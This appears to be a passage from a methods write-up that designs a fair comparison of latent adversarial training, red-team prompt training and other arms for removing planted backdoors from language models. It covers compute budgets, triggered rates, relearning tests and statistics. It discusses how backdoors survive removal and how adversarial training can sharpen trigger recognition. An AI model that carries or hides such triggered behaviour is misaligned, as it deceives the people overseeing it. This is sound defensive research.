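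Tuning needs its own budget, which is easiest to count in trials, each a full training run with one combination of settings. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025) illustrate the risk of poor tuning in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, which examined claims that newer optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as the usual one. Against a well-tuned baseline, the speedup was smaller than claimed, and it fell to 1.1 times for models with 1.2 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues also warn against copying one optimizer's settings to another. Likewise, a learning rate that suits LAT shouldn't automatically be used for DPO.

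The defenders choose all settings on the development backdoors, where they may know the triggers, then freeze those settings, including the number of steps, before treating the test models. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimizers can flip during training, so the comparison should use the results at the end of each run. Using the final results also prevents anyone from stopping when the backdoor has only temporarily disappeared.

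### What to measure

The main outcome is the triggered rate, measured with the exact trigger rather than near misses. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* sometimes sharpened the model's recognition of its trigger, so that near misses became less likely to produce the bad behaviour. A red team that tested only its own guesses at the trigger would have seen an improvement while the backdoor remained.

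Four more outcomes are needed.

A judge that doesn't know which arm produced an answer should look for the planted behaviour in any wording. People should check a sample of the judge's decisions.

The planting team searches each treated model for alternative triggers, which are new strings that bring back the backdoor behaviour. It runs the same search on a model that never had a backdoor, because some strings will work as ordinary jailbreaks.

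*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) proposes training treated models further to see how easily a backdoor comes back.

One version of the test is to continue training on ordinary data and check the trigger at regular intervals. A harsher version is to train on a couple of triggered examples with bad answers. Sheshadri and colleagues did something similar with hazardous knowledge they had tried to remove from a model. They trained on the same two examples for up to 20 steps, which recovered an average of 75% of the lost performance after methods without LAT and 60% after methods with it. For backdoors, the test needs a clean model as a control. If the treated model relearns the behaviour much faster than the clean one learns it, some of the old mechanism has probably survived.

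Someone could pilot this test with few resources on the four LAT-treated contest models listed on the project's Hugging Face page, *LLM LAT*.

The teams agree in advance how much loss of capability is acceptable, for instance two points on MMLU, five on Math-500 and two more refusals per hundred harmless requests. These limits are assumptions, and a developer might choose others. A run that exceeds any of them counts as a failure, however low its triggered rate. Without this rule, BEEAR's 8% triggered rate in the tests by Iwahana and colleagues would look like a success, even though the model had become nearly useless.

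### A worked design: how many runs

The design below uses thirteen treatments on the 8B models (six arms at each of two knowledge levels, plus the known-trigger reference). To save money, the 70B model gets only three treatments (no adversary, red-team prompts and targeted LAT), all at the lower knowledge level. The 70B model has its own development backdoor because settings that work at 8B may not work at 70B. The twelve tuning trials and six test runs per treatment are assumptions.

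| Stage | Treatments | Backdoors | Runs of each | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning, 8B | 13 | 2 | 12 | 312 |
| Testing, 8B | 13 | 3 | 6 | 234 |
| Tuning, 70B | 3 | 1 | 12 | 36 |
| Testing, 70B | 3 | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| All | | | | 600 |

Each DPO-LAT run took Sheshadri and colleagues less than 12 hours on one GPU. If every run here took the full 12 hours at 8B, and the time grew in proportion to the model's size, the smaller models would need about 6,600 GPU-hours and the 70B model about 5,700, even though the 70B model accounts for only 54 of the 600 runs. This is a large project for a university group but a small one for a major AI company.

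### Turning LAT's budget into baseline steps

Suppose LAT trains for 1,024 steps on batches of 16, as in the 2024 experiment, and makes eight search steps before each update. The eight is an assumption. By the earlier estimate, such a LAT step takes about 2.8 times as much arithmetic as a step of plain DPO. The arm without an adversary should therefore run for

1,024 × 2.8 ≈ 2,900 steps

or about 1,900 more than LAT. The noise arm gets roughly the same number, because drawing random noise costs almost nothing. Matching passes through the network instead of arithmetic would give both arms about 3,800 steps.

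The red-team arm can keep its 1,024 training steps and spend the rest on finding prompts. With N weights and T tokens per text, a plain DPO step takes 16NT operations per example, so the arithmetic left for the search is

1.8 × 1,024 steps × 16 examples × 16NT ≈ 472,000NT

If the prompt writer, the target model and the judge are all the same size and each processes about T tokens per attempt, each uses 2NT FLOPs. An attempt then takes 6NT, so the red team can try almost 80,000 prompts, or nearly five for every training example. If the prompt writer is ten times larger than the target, an attempt takes 24NT and the number of prompts falls to about 20,000.

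The same compute budget allows far fewer optimised input attacks. At the pass counts given earlier, an R2D2 attack takes about 5,140NT of compute, so the budget covers about 90 of them, or one every 11 training steps.

### How many prompts, and why they aren't enough

How many triggered prompts would it take to tell a method that leaves a triggered rate of 5% from one that leaves 15%? The formulas for standard errors in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, lead to a simple estimate. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference,

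n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.85) / (0.15 − 0.05)² ≈ 137

prompts per arm. A common variant of the formula gives 141, so 140 is a reasonable target.

Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. Miller recommends comparing the models question by question, which removes some of the noise caused by differences in question difficulty. In the most favourable case, every prompt that still sets off the better model also sets off the worse one, and about 71 prompts are enough.

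Rewordings have the opposite effect. Twenty requests in seven wordings each make 140 prompts, but only 20 independent observations if a model treats all seven wordings alike. Miller found that allowing for related questions could make a standard error three times as large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) addresses this by resampling whole questions, with all their rewordings, when estimating the uncertainty. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, includes the standard tools for this sort of analysis.

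The calculation so far accounts only for the choice of prompts. Two runs of the same method can also end with different triggered rates if they use different random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training data. Suppose the true rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of five percentage points, which the 2024 results make plausible. Their standard error of 0.3 over five runs implies a standard deviation of about 0.7 reward points, or 4% to 8% of the trigger's original effect, depending on the model.

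With one run per arm and 140 prompts, the standard error of the difference becomes

√(2 × 0.05² + 0.175 / 140) ≈ 0.079

The 0.175 is the sum in brackets from the previous formula. Variation between runs raises the standard error from 3.5 points to 7.9, so a real difference of ten points would reach significance only about a quarter of the time. A test based on prompts alone ignores this variation. If two methods were equally good and left an average rate of 10%, such a test would show a significant difference between them more than a third of the time.

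Adding runs can fix this problem, which adding prompts can't do. With six runs per arm and 140 prompts per run, the chance of detecting the ten-point difference returns to about 80%. The first run in every arm should use one set of prompts, the second run another set, and so on, so that the arms can be compared directly without testing every run on the same few prompts.

Six runs on each backdoor could show convincingly that LAT is better on that backdoor, but four test backdoors are too few to support a general claim. *Winning by Peeking* counts wins and losses across datasets and applies a sign test, which calculates how often such a lopsided result would happen by chance. If LAT beat red-team training on all four backdoors, the two-sided p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125. Getting below 0.05 would take six wins out of six.

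### Reading the results

The teams should name one main comparison in advance. The natural choice is targeted LAT against red-team prompts at the lower knowledge level. With six arms and five outcomes, anyone who looks through all the pairs afterwards will almost certainly find a striking difference.

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| LAT beats both text arms and random noise on most backdoors | Attacks on activations have a real advantage at this budget |
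| LAT and the arm with no adversary do equally well | Extra training explains LAT's earlier advantage over DPO |
| LAT and random noise do equally well, and both beat no adversary | Disturbing the activations helps, but the adversary's search adds little |
| LAT beats red-team prompts but not optimised input attacks | The red team's way of searching was the problem, not text |
| LAT wins only with data from the attacker's source | The close match in data was important to the 2024 result |
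| LAT wins on the fixed string and red-team prompts win on the contextual trigger | The better method depends on the trigger |
| The combined arm beats both of its parts | The methods find different weaknesses |
| Only training on the known trigger works | The backdoor is removable, but every search missed it |
| Even training on the known trigger fails | The budget is too small or the backdoor too hard for a useful test |
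| LAT reaches a low triggered rate, but the behaviour soon returns | LAT suppressed the backdoor |

A result of "no significant difference" may only mean that the experiment was too small. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses safeguards that would work here. It compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be noise, and sets in advance how small a difference must be to count as equivalence. The known-trigger reference can serve as a positive control, a treatment that should work if the experiment is sound.

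Showing that the two methods work equally well takes a lot of data. If the true triggered rate is 5% after either method, showing that the rates differ by less than five points would take about 325 prompts per arm, even without variation between runs. With the variation assumed above, it would take about 20 runs per arm at 140 prompts each. The six-run design could show only that the rates are within about ten points of each other.

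### Common mistakes and whom they favour

Most shortcuts in such an experiment have a predictable direction, although a few depend on the details.

| Mistake | Favours |
|---|---|
| Giving plain DPO the same number of steps as LAT | LAT over plain DPO |
| Using red-team prompts from before training and never updating them | LAT |
| Giving LAT bad answers from the attacker's data, but not showing them to the red team | LAT |
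| Ignoring lost capability | Usually LAT, because a loose perturbation bound can do a lot of damage |
| Leaving out the cost of writing and judging prompts | Red-team training |
| Using a famous trigger | Red-team training |
| Telling the text arms the trigger's length or position | Red-team training and optimised input attacks |
| Testing only near misses of the trigger | Red-team training |
| Choosing settings with the test trigger | The method with more settings, usually LAT |
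| Keeping each run's best checkpoint | The method whose results fluctuate more |
| Testing on backdoors that ordinary training removes | Neither; all the arms look equally good |
| Treating rewordings as independent prompts | Whichever method is ahead, by making its lead look more certain |

Several of these mistakes can occur together and partly cancel out, but the cancellation is unreliable. If one large error favours LAT and another favours red-team training, the result is hard to interpret, even if the final numbers look reasonable.

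### Equal compute or the best achievable result?

Researchers could reasonably disagree with the rule that every arm gets the same compute. They could instead let each arm use as much as it needs to reach its best result, and then compare those results.

Giving both methods equal compute prevents a team from winning just by using more of it. This rule is easy to check and answers a practical question for a developer with a limited budget. But the choice of budget can decide the winner. In the worked example, LAT's budget allows so few R2D2 attacks that R2D2 would hardly get started, and its failure would be unsurprising.

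Letting each method reach its best result avoids this problem. A company that suspected a dangerous backdoor in an important model would probably spend far more than LAT requires, since removal training costs little compared with building the model. But it is hard to know when to stop. A red team that has failed with a million prompts might succeed with the next thousand, so its supporters can always ask for more time. The rule also favors the method whose team has more money or enthusiasm.

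Giving both methods the same number of tuning trials raises a similar dispute. LAT has more settings to tune than plain DPO, so a random combination is less likely to work well. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of DPO's combinations work well but only 10% of LAT's do. Twelve random trials would find a good combination for DPO 99% of the time and for LAT 72% of the time. LAT would need about 30 trials to reach 96%. Equal trials therefore put LAT at a disadvantage, though a developer who used LAT would have the same difficulty finding a good combination.

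Reporting results at several tuning budgets helps, because a ranking found at one budget may not hold at another. *Show Your Work* (2019) plotted the performance that researchers could expect from several language-processing models as the tuning budget grew, and the ranking of the models changed with the budget.

The fairer rule depends on the claim. Equal compute is right for deciding which method a developer should try first. But people draw a stronger conclusion from the two 2024 results, that training against text fails where training against activations succeeds. Red-team training could do worse than LAT on the same compute without establishing this, because it might just need more compute to get the same result. For this claim, the best result each method can achieve matters more.

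A practical compromise is to run the whole comparison at equal compute first. Then, on each backdoor where red-team training lost, the defenders triple its compute budget and try again. They stop when tripling lowers the triggered rate on the development backdoors by less than two points, again an assumed threshold. If red-team training catches up at nine times the compute, LAT's advantage is that it needs less compute. If red-team training's triggered rate levels off well above LAT's, that would be much better evidence that the red team's prompts miss something the latent attack can reach.
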